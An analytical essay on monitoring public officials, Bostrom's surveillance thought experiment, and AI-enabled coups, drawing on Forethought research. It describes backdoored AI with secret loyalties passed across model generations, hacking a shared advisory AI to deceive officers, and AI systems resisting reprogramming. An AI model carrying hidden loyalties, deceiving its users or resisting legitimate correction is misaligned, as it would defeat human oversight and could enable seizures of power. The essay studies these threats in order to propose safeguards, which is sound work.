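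People who request government records may get less in future. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that National Archives guidance exempts officials from record-keeping rules when they use AI for "personal convenience". That exception makes sense for tidying up a sentence, but it would be dangerous if an official could ask a chatbot which of his staff sound disloyal and claim that no record was needed.

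Even a false rumour of monitoring could have silenced people, because deterrence depends on what people expect. An employee who believes that software reads her messages will stop criticising a policy whether or not the software exists. One manager reportedly told staff to be careful what they said, typed and did. In Java, an audit threat reduced theft partly because people in the villages had good reason to believe it. A threat to monitor speech can work in the same way, and making one takes almost no effort.

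AI makes the threat more believable because software can read everything, and people know that managers never had time to. Sarah Block, an employment lawyer interviewed in *Musk’s DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (Ivanova, 2025), said that agencies could always have read their employees' email but generally weren't doing so. Suppose 15,000 employees send 50 messages each a day. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 260 full-time staff, whereas software could do it cheaply.

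Other evidence suggests that some people wanted to identify the president's critics. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump ally offered Zeldin dirt on EPA staff*, published an email sent eight days before the Reuters report. In it, an analyst at a Trump-aligned think tank offered Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, the names of employees who had criticised the administration. The email doesn't show that Zeldin accepted. But that July, without needing surveillance to identify them, the agency put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a public letter criticising its policies.

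The administration also invited EPA staff to inform on colleagues who were still working on diversity programmes. The agency told ProPublica that no employee had reported a colleague to its inbox. Employees can refuse to inform on each other, but a loyalty check run by software that reads everyone's messages doesn't need their cooperation.

### Who controls the monitoring?

The table compares China's discipline system with the two American cases.

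| | China's discipline commissions | US insider-threat programmes | Alleged monitoring at the EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target? | The party leadership | The president, through published orders, and the agencies | Reportedly DOGE and political appointees |
| Who sees the results? | Discipline officials and party leaders | Security staff, and investigators if they open a case | Unknown |
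| Who can appeal? | The person punished, to the same commission and then the one above | Dismissed employees, though not usually over the merits of losing a clearance | Dismissed employees, if they can discover the reason |
| Who monitors the top? | The party itself | Inspectors general, Congress and courts | The same bodies, if they learn of it |

Both countries let the top leader influence the target of monitoring, but an American president has to work within laws he didn't write. Block points out that punishing a civil servant for partisan reasons is illegal. In September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked an essay question that asked job applicants how they would advance the president's policies. According to FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* (2026), the judge thought the unions challenging the question were likely to show that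 the government has no legitimate interest in applicants' political beliefs. The order covers only hiring, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese court issuing a similar one against the party.

Secrecy makes the right of appeal much less useful. An EPA employee who loses her job in budget cuts may never learn that software had flagged her messages. If she did, she could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' cases. The administration has moved to take that right away from about 50,000 employees in posts that influence policy. A Chinese official has less recourse to lose, because a court will normally hear his case only if prosecutors charge him, and Chinese courts convict nearly all defendants.

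China monitors even very senior officials. Global Times' *Guiding principles from CPC plenum in focus* (2026) reports that since 2012 the commissions have punished 963 officials of the rank that the Central Committee supervises directly. But an investigator who suspected Xi of misconduct would have nobody independent to report it to.

American presidents face more checks, though some have weakened. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the EPA's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. In *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs*, an analysis for the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, Dylus-Yukins and Payne (2026) found that agencies complied less with federal ethics rules in 2025 and persistently failed to report and prosecute violations. If a government monitors ordinary staff more and their superiors less, it gains control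 over its employees without becoming more honest.

### Misconduct or loyalty?

A government can monitor its officials for misconduct, meaning acts that a published rule forbids, regardless of who commits them or what they think of the ruler. It can also monitor them for loyalty, to find people who might oppose the ruler. The same software can serve either purpose, so outsiders need a way to tell how it is being used.

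One can test software that monitors messages by swapping the names in them. Suppose one EPA employee writes that the president's plan for a river is a disaster, and another writes the same about the previous president's plan. If the software flags only the first message, it is monitoring loyalty. Anyone with the keyword lists that PEER requested could run this test in an afternoon.

An administration might reply that it needs some loyalty from its staff. The think tank that wrote to Zeldin belongs to a movement that blames career officials for frustrating Trump's policies in his first term. Voters can reasonably expect officials to carry out the lawful instructions of the government they elected, and an official who secretly delays a permit she has been told to issue is guilty of misconduct. But her managers can find the delay by checking the permits. They don't need to know what she thinks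 of the president, since an official who despises him may still issue every permit on time.

Swapping names doesn't help when the charge is bribery and the bribes are real. A ruler can then favour his allies by choosing which cases to pursue. Suppose 200 officials have equally suspicious wealth and half of them owe their careers to him. If investigators charge 40 of the others and only five of his people, all 45 may be guilty, but officials are still much safer in his circle. Someone independent can detect this only by seeing the cases that investigators dropped as well as those they brought. The Chinese commissions dealt with more than two million leads in the first nine months of 2026, and nobody outside the party can check which ones they set aside.

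It also matters how a monitoring system treats an official who refuses an illegal order or reports her boss for giving one. A system that monitors misconduct should leave her alone and investigate him, because she followed the rules, while one that monitors loyalty would probably flag her first. The American insider-threat order formally protects her if she reports through the approved channels, but she still depends on an inspector general or an appeals board that the president cannot intimidate.

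## Bostrom's thought experiment of monitoring everyone

Even Zero Trust, the Chinese anti-corruption software, covered only officials and the people close to them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a system that records almost everything that everyone on Earth says and does. He is worried about weapons rather than bribes, but his argument is probably the strongest case for near-total monitoring because it starts from a threat that partial monitoring might not contain.

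### A weapon anyone could make

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

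The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in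 a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

A civilisation might not know that it was in this position. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each sealed in a thin layer of oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the sand alight. The magnesium might then burn hot enough to release more oxygen from the air and spread the fire across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, and the example doesn't show that Earth has a similar undiscovered danger. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be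 unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

Deterrence fails against such a weapon. Someone who expects or wants to die in the explosion has almost nothing to lose, so even the certainty of being detected won't deter him. Punishing him afterwards can't undo the damage to the city. The state therefore has to intercept him while he is still preparing.

Most serious threats don't require monitoring everyone. Bostrom notes that if the danger came from millions of people polluting the air, the state could punish polluters after the fact and tolerate a few who escaped.

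### How reliable interception has to be

Suppose 100 people try to use the weapon each year, or one in eighty of the 8,000. (These numbers are an illustration, not Bostrom's.) If the state stops each attempt with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that none succeeds is s^100. For that chance to be 99%, s has to be 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.9999, which means the state can miss only about one attempt in 10,000.

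| Chance of stopping each attempt | Chance that none succeeds in a year | Chance that none succeeds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 99% |

How much this matters depends on the weapon. If each successful bombing destroys one city, stopping 99% of attempts saves 99 cities a year. But if a single successful attack releases a pathogen that kills billions, stopping 99% of attempts probably delays the catastrophe by only a year or so. The case for near-total monitoring is therefore much stronger for the pathogen than for the bomb.

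In the pathogen scenario, every country would also have to take part. Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery to prevent an attack. He says a country that refused because it valued privacy too highly would be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom calls his imagined system the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.

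If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that never closes. A "freedom officer" there reviews the video and audio and decides what to do. She can ask the wearer to explain himself or show her a better view, or she can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. They can't avoid monitoring by sending coded messages, because the cameras can see what they type.

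The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use the system.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate of what tags would cost now. He thinks that at that price the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

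Only AI could sort through eight billion feeds, but officers would struggle to review its alerts reliably. Suppose the software wrongly flags each person once in 10,000 days, or about once every 27 years. That produces 800,000 false alerts a day, or 292 million a year, compared with 100 real attempts. An officer who reviewed 50 alerts a day, 250 days a year, would expect to see one real attempt every 230 years or so. Yet she and the software together can miss only one attempt in 10,000. Staged attempts might keep her alert, the way fake bomb images test airport screeners, but it is doubtful that anyone could be that reliable.

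The errors would also harm many innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom says that comprehensive surveillance and strong global governance would protect against many possible black balls, and that this is a considerable reason in favour of them. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. He explicitly offers no judgement on whether it outweighs the reasons against, and he doesn't recommend building the system outright.

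He also warns that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could impose its views on people now protected by anonymity. If a bad ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. The first steps he suggests are much narrower than monitoring everyone. They include background checks for staff in certain laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous biological materials.

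More controversially, Bostrom considers building a system like the Panopticon in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He reasons that a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. The world would then have days or hours to respond, but the system would take many years to build.

Bostrom accepts that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler would only have to switch the system on. But he replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. This assumes that the careful project's safeguards would survive a panic, when a frightened government might well remove them and keep the cameras.

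### Would the state be the greater danger?

The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia for four years in the 1970s, murdered about a quarter of the population. A world government that killed the same share of people would easily exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation. States have committed mass murder many times, but no individual acting alone has yet destroyed a city. So a state powerful enough to stop every plotter might be more dangerous than the plotters.

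Such a state would also have reasons to behave badly, even if its founders meant well. It could protect humanity only while it stayed in power, so it might come to treat all opposition as a threat to human survival. It might develop terrible weapons itself to stay ahead of rebels. It might also suppress useful inventions that could shift power away from it, possibly including vaccines or protective equipment that would have made the surveillance unnecessary.

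One reply is that the pathogen would not have been a black ball if good vaccines were going to arrive in time. This is true by Bostrom's definition, but nobody would know in advance whether a vaccine was coming. Another reply is that the monitoring could be temporary. Someone would then have to be able to end it against the wishes of those in charge, and the tags would reveal anyone who tried to organise this.

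The economist Bryan Caplan is particularly worried that fear of global catastrophes will lead governments to adopt widespread surveillance that a totalitarian movement could then take over. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a study by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites his concern and explains why past totalitarian regimes have not lasted. Foreign armies defeated some, including the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Others faced resistance at home, or changed after a leader died or stepped down. A regime that controlled a worldwide tag system would avoid most of these dangers. It would have no foreign enemies, the system's cameras would expose resistance early, and an AI system could keep pursuing a dictator's goals after his death.

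80,000 Hours puts the chance of such a permanent regime below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. That estimate is for the world in general, and building the tags would presumably raise the chance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a black ball of this kind exists and a 50% chance that the tags would stop it. The tags would then reduce the risk of devastation by five percentage points. If they also raised the chance of permanent tyranny by five points, and tyranny is as bad as devastation, they would have no net benefit. Nobody knows any of these numbers well enough to say whether the tags would do more good than harm.

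The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance could create more people who want to destroy the world. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and she later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but the effect matters if it exists. If surveillance stops each attempt with a probability of 0.9999, doubling the number of attempts from 100 to 200 a year roughly doubles the yearly risk that one succeeds, from 1% to 2%.

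Ćirković would rather reduce the number of such people, by resisting totalitarian movements and helping those they have radicalised. Bostrom doubts this would help much. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because it is so uncertain how destructive a future weapon would be. Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies to find the black balls before anyone draws them. The map would help governments decide which research to avoid, but it would also be extremely useful to a terrorist.

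Nielsen isn't convinced that the benefits of the tags would outweigh the downsides, and suspects there are other solutions. He also asks why companies such as Apple, which know far more about most people than the East German secret police did, seem to have done much less harm. He proposes developing surveillance with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty, which would depend partly on privacy-preserving designs.

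### Monitoring dangerous things

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a simpler alternative: surveil things rather than people. If a weapon requires a rare ingredient or machine, a government can track that. This is roughly how the world controls nuclear weapons, since inspectors account for uranium and plutonium without monitoring every physicist.

Biology could work in a similar way. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, rather than anyone being allowed to buy a machine that makes it. A scientist who ordered part of a dangerous virus would attract attention, but nobody would record her private conversations.

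Monitoring the materials seems clearly better than freedom tags wherever it is possible. It fails in the easy-nukes case, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. It may also fail if the ingredients become common before anyone realises they are dangerous. So the argument for monitoring everyone depends on a weapon that is devastating, easy to make from ordinary materials and impossible to defend against in time. Such a weapon may exist, but a government that wants to monitor everyone should first have to show that monitoring the materials would not be enough.

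### Self-censorship

A freedom tag would affect people who never did anything suspicious. Bostrom expects that if everything were on the record, people might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney have also warned that AI surveillance will make people censor themselves.

In earlier research, Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the NSA's surveillance in June 2013. The readers were doing something legal and had no particular reason to think anyone was investigating them. Someone wearing a camera around their neck would have much more reason to be careful.

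Some of this caution would be harmless or even welcome, since people might shout at waiters less. But it would also make official misconduct harder to discover. If an employee gave a journalist a log like the one that exposed the Texas abortion search, both their tags would record the exchange.

### Who monitors the freedom officers?

The freedom officers in the monitoring stations would have far more power than almost anyone they watched through the tags. Bostrom addresses this in one sentence, saying that AI software and human overseers would closely monitor everything the officers did, to prevent abuse. He doesn't say who would appoint the overseers or who would monitor them.

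In a footnote, he suggests replacing some of the officers' work with a kind of jury. When the software flagged a feed, the system would remove identifying details and send it to 100 randomly chosen citizens. If at least ten voted to investigate, the authorities would receive the original feed. This would make it much harder for officers to misuse the system, for example by spying on an ex-husband.

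The low threshold helps the jury catch plots. If a quarter of the public would recognise a real plot and the jurors voted independently, the jury would miss only about one in 23,000 real plots. But the low threshold gives small minorities a lot of power. If one person in ten would vote to investigate anybody planning a protest, the jury would send about 55% of the protesters it saw to the authorities.

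The jury would also see only what the software sent it. Whoever controlled the software could set it to ignore the ruler's friends, and the jurors would not know. As with China's discipline commissions, an outsider would need to check the cases that never went forward.

Bostrom's most serious proposal is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to approve the system's operation, and each decision-maker would see only the information she needed. This could prevent one person from taking over the system, but it might reduce the reliability that justified building it. Suppose three bodies had to approve every interception, and each wrongly refused or responded too late in one case in 10,000. Even if nothing else went wrong, the chance of stopping each attempt would fall to about 0.9997, and the chance of a year without a disaster to 97%. If the bodies approved only the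 general rules, they would avoid the delay, but they couldn't stop an officer from misusing her powers in a particular case.

Interception also makes abuse harder to prove. After a bombing, a court can ask whether the suspect planted the bomb. If police arrest him beforehand, the court has to judge what he was going to do, and much of the evidence will be footage that the monitoring station selected.

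Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building a system that works and is "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice. He warns that people could subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, or discover its flaws only after it had run normally for some time. These warnings are fair, but they don't solve the problem of the monitors.

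Bostrom argues for extreme precautions because, among billions of people, a few will want to do the worst thing their powers allow. The same reasoning suggests that abuse by the people running the system is a serious problem. People who want to rule others are surely much more common than people who want to destroy the world, and they are more likely to seek jobs running the monitoring stations. The system might stop a man with a homemade bomb, but it has no comparable way to stop its own director, because the officers who would have to intercept him take his orders.

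## AI-enabled coups

The director of Bostrom's surveillance system could order his freedom officers to help him seize power, but any of them might refuse or warn outsiders. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems do work that once required many human supporters, so a plotter has fewer people to persuade and fewer who could betray him.

### Why punishment comes too late

The courts can punish a general who tries to seize the state only if someone stops him in time. If p is the chance of that, S what he loses by failing and G what he gains by succeeding, the attempt does not pay when

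p × S ≥ (1 − p) × G, or, rearranged, p ≥ G / (G + S).

If a general values ruling the country at 100 times what he stands to lose, the probability of detection has to be about 99% to deter him. Doubling the sanction for a bribe halves the detection probability needed to deter it, but doubling the sanction for this general lowers the threshold only from 99% to 98%, so harsher sentences for treason would barely affect him.

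A coup leader's followers are much easier to deter than he is, because they share the risk of prison but won't get to rule the country. Suppose a colonel expects a promotion if the coup succeeds and prison if it fails, and he values the promotion at a tenth of what he would lose by going to prison. Joining is a bad bet for him once the chance of failure passes about 9%. AI could weaken this deterrent, because the people a plotter could replace with machines are mostly followers.

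A successful coup doesn't always protect its leader from prosecution permanently. The South Korean general Chun Doo-hwan began seizing power with a mutiny in 1979 and ruled until 1988. In 1996, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026), a court sentenced him to death for leading an insurrection, and he received life imprisonment on appeal. The courts could try him because South Korea had since become a democracy.

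### Accomplices as a safeguard

The table illustrates how the risk of exposure grows with the number of accomplices. It uses an invented figure, a 5% chance that each accomplice exposes the plot, independently of the others. A plot with n accomplices therefore stays secret with probability 0.95^n. The last column shows the share of secret plots that monitors would have to stop to reach the 99% threshold, assuming that every exposed plot fails.

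| Accomplices | Chance that the plot stays secret | Share of secret plots that monitors must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1% | None |
| 50 | 8% | 87% |
| 20 | 36% | 97% |
| 5 | 77% | 98.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 99% |

A plot that needs 90 accomplices is likely enough to leak that no one has to monitor the plotter, but if he needs only five, monitoring has to be almost perfect.

Real accomplices are less likely to talk than this suggests, because a plotter picks people he trusts, and they have good reason to keep quiet if they expect him to win. He can also make secrecy easier by waiting until the last minute to tell most of the people he needs, but then he is relying on people who have never agreed to help him.

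### Seoul, December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television and sent troops to the National Assembly. He had called eleven ministers to his office shortly before and given others too little notice or none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Several who attended later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views.

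Few people had time to leak the plan, but Yoon still needed soldiers to carry it out. Tokson describes how staff and lawmakers barricaded doorways and pushed the troops back, and the soldiers did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle, he pulled it free and pointed it at her. She asked, "Aren't you ashamed of yourself?" and he backed down. Lawmakers got past the soldiers and police blocking the building and voted to end martial law, which had lasted only hours.

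The soldiers showed only partial restraint, since they had obeyed the order to go to the assembly. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that five former commanders received prison terms of nine to 18 years for sending troops and organising teams to arrest politicians. Yoon received a life sentence, which he has appealed. Weeks after the attempt, he used his presidential guards to resist arrest, so some armed men were still willing to protect him.

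The soldiers at the assembly hesitated long enough for the lawmakers to vote, whereas robots ordered to keep the doors shut might have carried out the order without delay. It is hard to know what the soldiers would have done if directly ordered to shoot.

### Replacing the followers

In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a plotter's need for soldiers and officials. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they said this was far beyond existing systems, though many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years. They worry most about plots by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

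A head of state could openly demand machines loyal to him. For example, a country that fears a rival might rush to buy robot soldiers, and its president might insist that they follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. If the developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first, they may well comply when he orders them to surround parliament. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that current American law might allow the military to program such robots simply to follow the president.

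The chief executive of an AI company has no such authority over an army. He would need secret loyalties, meaning that AI systems appear to serve their users while pursuing one person's hidden aims. The report describes how he might create them:

1. He replaces the engineers who might notice with AI systems that obey him.
2. He orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
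3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the systems it helps to design.
4. The army buys some of these systems, which pass its tests and wait for his order.

When the report came out, the researchers thought it would be very hard to slip a secret loyalty into a leading AI system unnoticed. Davidson mentions further obstacles. Someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the AI. An army would also use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one, and its contractors might notice flaws in the designs.

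The executive might also worry that an AI trained to deceive everyone else is deceiving him too. Davidson doubts this would stop him, because the company could check for hidden goals with private tests it never taught the AI to pass, and could trust the results. That is possible, but the executive's life would depend on those tests being right.

The report also warns that a few people could get exclusive access to the most capable AI. They might use it to hack military robots, design new weapons or find legal ways around the checks on their power. Companies have good reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from the public, because terrorists could use them. But the report strongly advises against limiting those capabilities to one person or organisation, because nobody else could match whoever had them. A government that restricts powerful AI to a single trusted group may therefore reduce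 the risk from terrorists while increasing the risk of a coup.

### How much force a coup needs

A coup can succeed without the support of most of the army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the generals already support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers start to back the plotters because they expect them to win. A tenth of the army can win this way if the other nine-tenths oppose the coup but don't know that their colleagues oppose it too.

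Davidson thinks that 10% of an automated army could also be enough for a coup, provided the other robots did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Robots that stop when they are unsure what to do would then help the plotter, even though stopping seems safe. The report also describes officers who all take advice from the same AI system. Plotters could hack it and make it tell every officer that the rest of the military had joined the coup.

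### Losing control without a coup

Tokson makes a similar argument about the police. An automated force needs fewer officers, so a commander who wants to dominate a city has fewer people to win over. Machines won't hesitate out of shame, and fully automating the work can leave nobody to blow the whistle. He recommends that human operators direct most uses of deadly force by police robots. An operator could then refuse an order, but if one operator controlled a hundred robots, a commander would need to persuade only one person instead of a hundred officers.

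*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose this protection without anybody planning a coup. A government that antagonises its soldiers and police too much, or badly harms the communities they come from, risks that they will overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Citizens can also protest and, as a last resort, revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that both checks weaken if a government automates its forces and uses AI to predict unrest.

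Hadshar described a quieter version in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Elections continue, but biased AI systems help parties choose candidates, and voters who no longer have jobs pick whoever offers the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe. The coup formula does not help here because no one makes an attempt that others could stop.

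### Machines that refuse orders

The researcher Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that democracies avoid coups partly because rival factions expect to do better by following the rules. A party that loses an election expects decent treatment and another chance to win. Human loyalties also protect the system, but AI could suddenly replace many of the people who hold them. Shulman therefore thinks AI soldiers and police must refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers are supposed to, and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. Otherwise, a plotter could change their software before giving the orders.

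A machine that resists reprogramming might also resist a legitimate repair if it misjudged who had authority to make one. Shulman would want rival factions to audit these systems together and a large majority to approve the principles they follow. But it may be legally unclear who has authority. He notes that in several Latin American crises, the president and congress opposed each other, the supreme court backed one of them or was divided, and the army settled the dispute by choosing a side.

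Courts can disagree even about much smaller matters. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* describes a charge that Yoon had ordered an aide to write press guidance defending martial law with false claims. The trial court acquitted him on that charge, reasoning that the aide was not free to refuse such an instruction. The appeals court convicted him, saying that officials need not follow unlawful instructions. A robot at the door of parliament might have only seconds to decide whether an order was lawful, whereas the judges had more than a year.

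Forethought considers letting a committee decide unclear cases, as courts do now. But if AI soldiers always deferred to the committee, its members could stage a coup. This is another regress of monitors, which human soldiers can end by using their own judgement. For example, the army today would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature.

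### Dividing control

Forethought recommends law-following AI and logs of how people use it, but much of its advice is about dividing control. An army should buy its AI from several suppliers that rely on different developers, so that a secret loyalty in one developer's AI can't spread to every weapon. Separate officers should command separate groups of autonomous weapons, or orders to a large group should need approval from several people. Each weapon should have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on its AI to work.

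AI companies would have to give outside auditors access to their models and training data. Several people would review the code used to build a model, and the company would store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that anyone who later altered the model could be caught. Legislators from all major parties would learn what the most powerful systems can do.

A powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards before attempting a coup. Forethought replies that he could not rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and that abolishing the other safeguards would alarm people who still had the power to object. Many potential plotters may also be willing to seize power if they happened to control a robot army, but not to spend years dismantling safeguards to get one. That seems plausible, but the most determined plotters are also those with the largest G.

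### The narrow corridor

Keeping the state weak would not solve the problem. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that free societies survive in a narrow corridor between a state too weak to govern and one too strong for society to restrain. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the power of the state and of society in various countries. In these estimates, the United States ends up inside the corridor, with a strong state and a strong society. China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, as the state comes to dominate. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores low on both state and societal power. Because the estimates come from language models, they are more useful for illustrating the idea than for testing it.

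*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that highly capable AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, by strengthening state surveillance and control or by giving private groups so much power that the government loses its authority.

A president might carry out an AI-enabled coup because nobody can restrain the state, or a company might do so because the state is too weak to inspect what it builds. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up a dominant AI company, and the company's chief executive orders his robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones. A government strong enough to prevent this might be too strong for anyone to stop its president from seizing power. Hadshar warns that measures against particular power grabs could merely shift the risk from one set of people to another. A country that gives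 its executive branch more power over AI companies therefore needs to strengthen the courts and legislature that check it.

### Reasons for doubt

Parliament, the courts, newspapers and rival companies could also use AI to uncover a plot, and Forethought accepts that wide access would make a coup much harder. The disagreement is over whether these opponents' AI would be nearly as good as the plotter's. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a lead of a few months would matter much more if AI were speeding up its own development.

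Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, so nearly everyone has a reason to resist. But people might not notice in time, or the group might buy off those who could stop it. Even if a court used excellent AI to prove that the president had broken the law, there might be nobody willing to arrest him.

Another objection is that a robot army needs factories, metal, electricity and spare parts, and suppliers would probably notice someone building one privately. Forethought thinks automated factories might eventually let someone do this quickly and secretly, but that is the most speculative part of its argument. The objection is much weaker for a coup led by a president, because the state would already have bought the robots. The need for physical equipment also allows a fairly harmless kind of monitoring, since inspectors can count drones and visit factories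 without reading anyone's messages.

It is also uncertain when, or whether, AI will be capable of any of this. Shulman said the problem did not really apply to the systems of the time, because armies did not have fully automated tanks or planes. Hadshar said that if AI never advanced beyond its late 2025 level, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power. This uncertainty is a good reason not to adopt intrusive monitoring now, but a much weaker reason to delay rules about who may command military robots, because a president who already commands them has little reason to accept such rules.

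### More monitoring, but of fewer people

AI probably increases the monitoring a society needs to prevent a coup, because it can replace human accomplices who might have talked or refused to take part. The 99% threshold leaves monitors very little room for error.

But this monitoring can be narrow. It has to cover the people who can command military AI, change how it is trained or use the most powerful models without restrictions. Ordinary soldiers matter less to a plotter than they used to, so there is less reason to monitor them. Much of the checking can also be done on the AI systems themselves. Testers can run a military AI through thousands of simulated coups without invading anyone's privacy, which would be impossible with a regiment.

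Monitoring the whole population could make a coup easier by helping the new ruler find anyone who resisted. Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. The people who monitor those in command must be independent of them, unlike China's discipline commissions.

A country could avoid some of this monitoring by keeping more people in its chain of command. If an order to surround parliament has to pass through 90 officers, each of them can refuse it or warn someone. The army would react more slowly than a fully automated one, and in a crisis its generals would probably ask to remove the officers from the chain.

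## Monitoring how governments and AI companies use AI

An army that replaces its officers with AI loses people who might refuse an order, but it can record a machine's work much more easily than a person's. Suppose the customs service lets an AI system read container scans and decide which containers to open. An officer who has taken a $20,000 bribe to let a container through has to tell the system to release it. The system logs her instruction, so her phone calls and her time outside work can stay private.

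### Logs, flags and auditors

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published in 2026, applies this idea to military, intelligence, surveillance and police uses of AI. AI companies usually can't monitor these uses themselves, because contracts often forbid them to keep any data on what the customer does. Legislators often lack the access and technical skill to do it.

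Forethought wants Congress to make agencies log all their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records, which officials generally may not destroy without permission from the National Archives. This would presumably end the exemption for AI that officials use for "personal convenience". Someone, such as a court, also has to enforce the duty to keep records. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to keep its internal emails about the Project Meridian initiative. The Pentagon had already promised to keep them, but the judge did not think the promise was enough.

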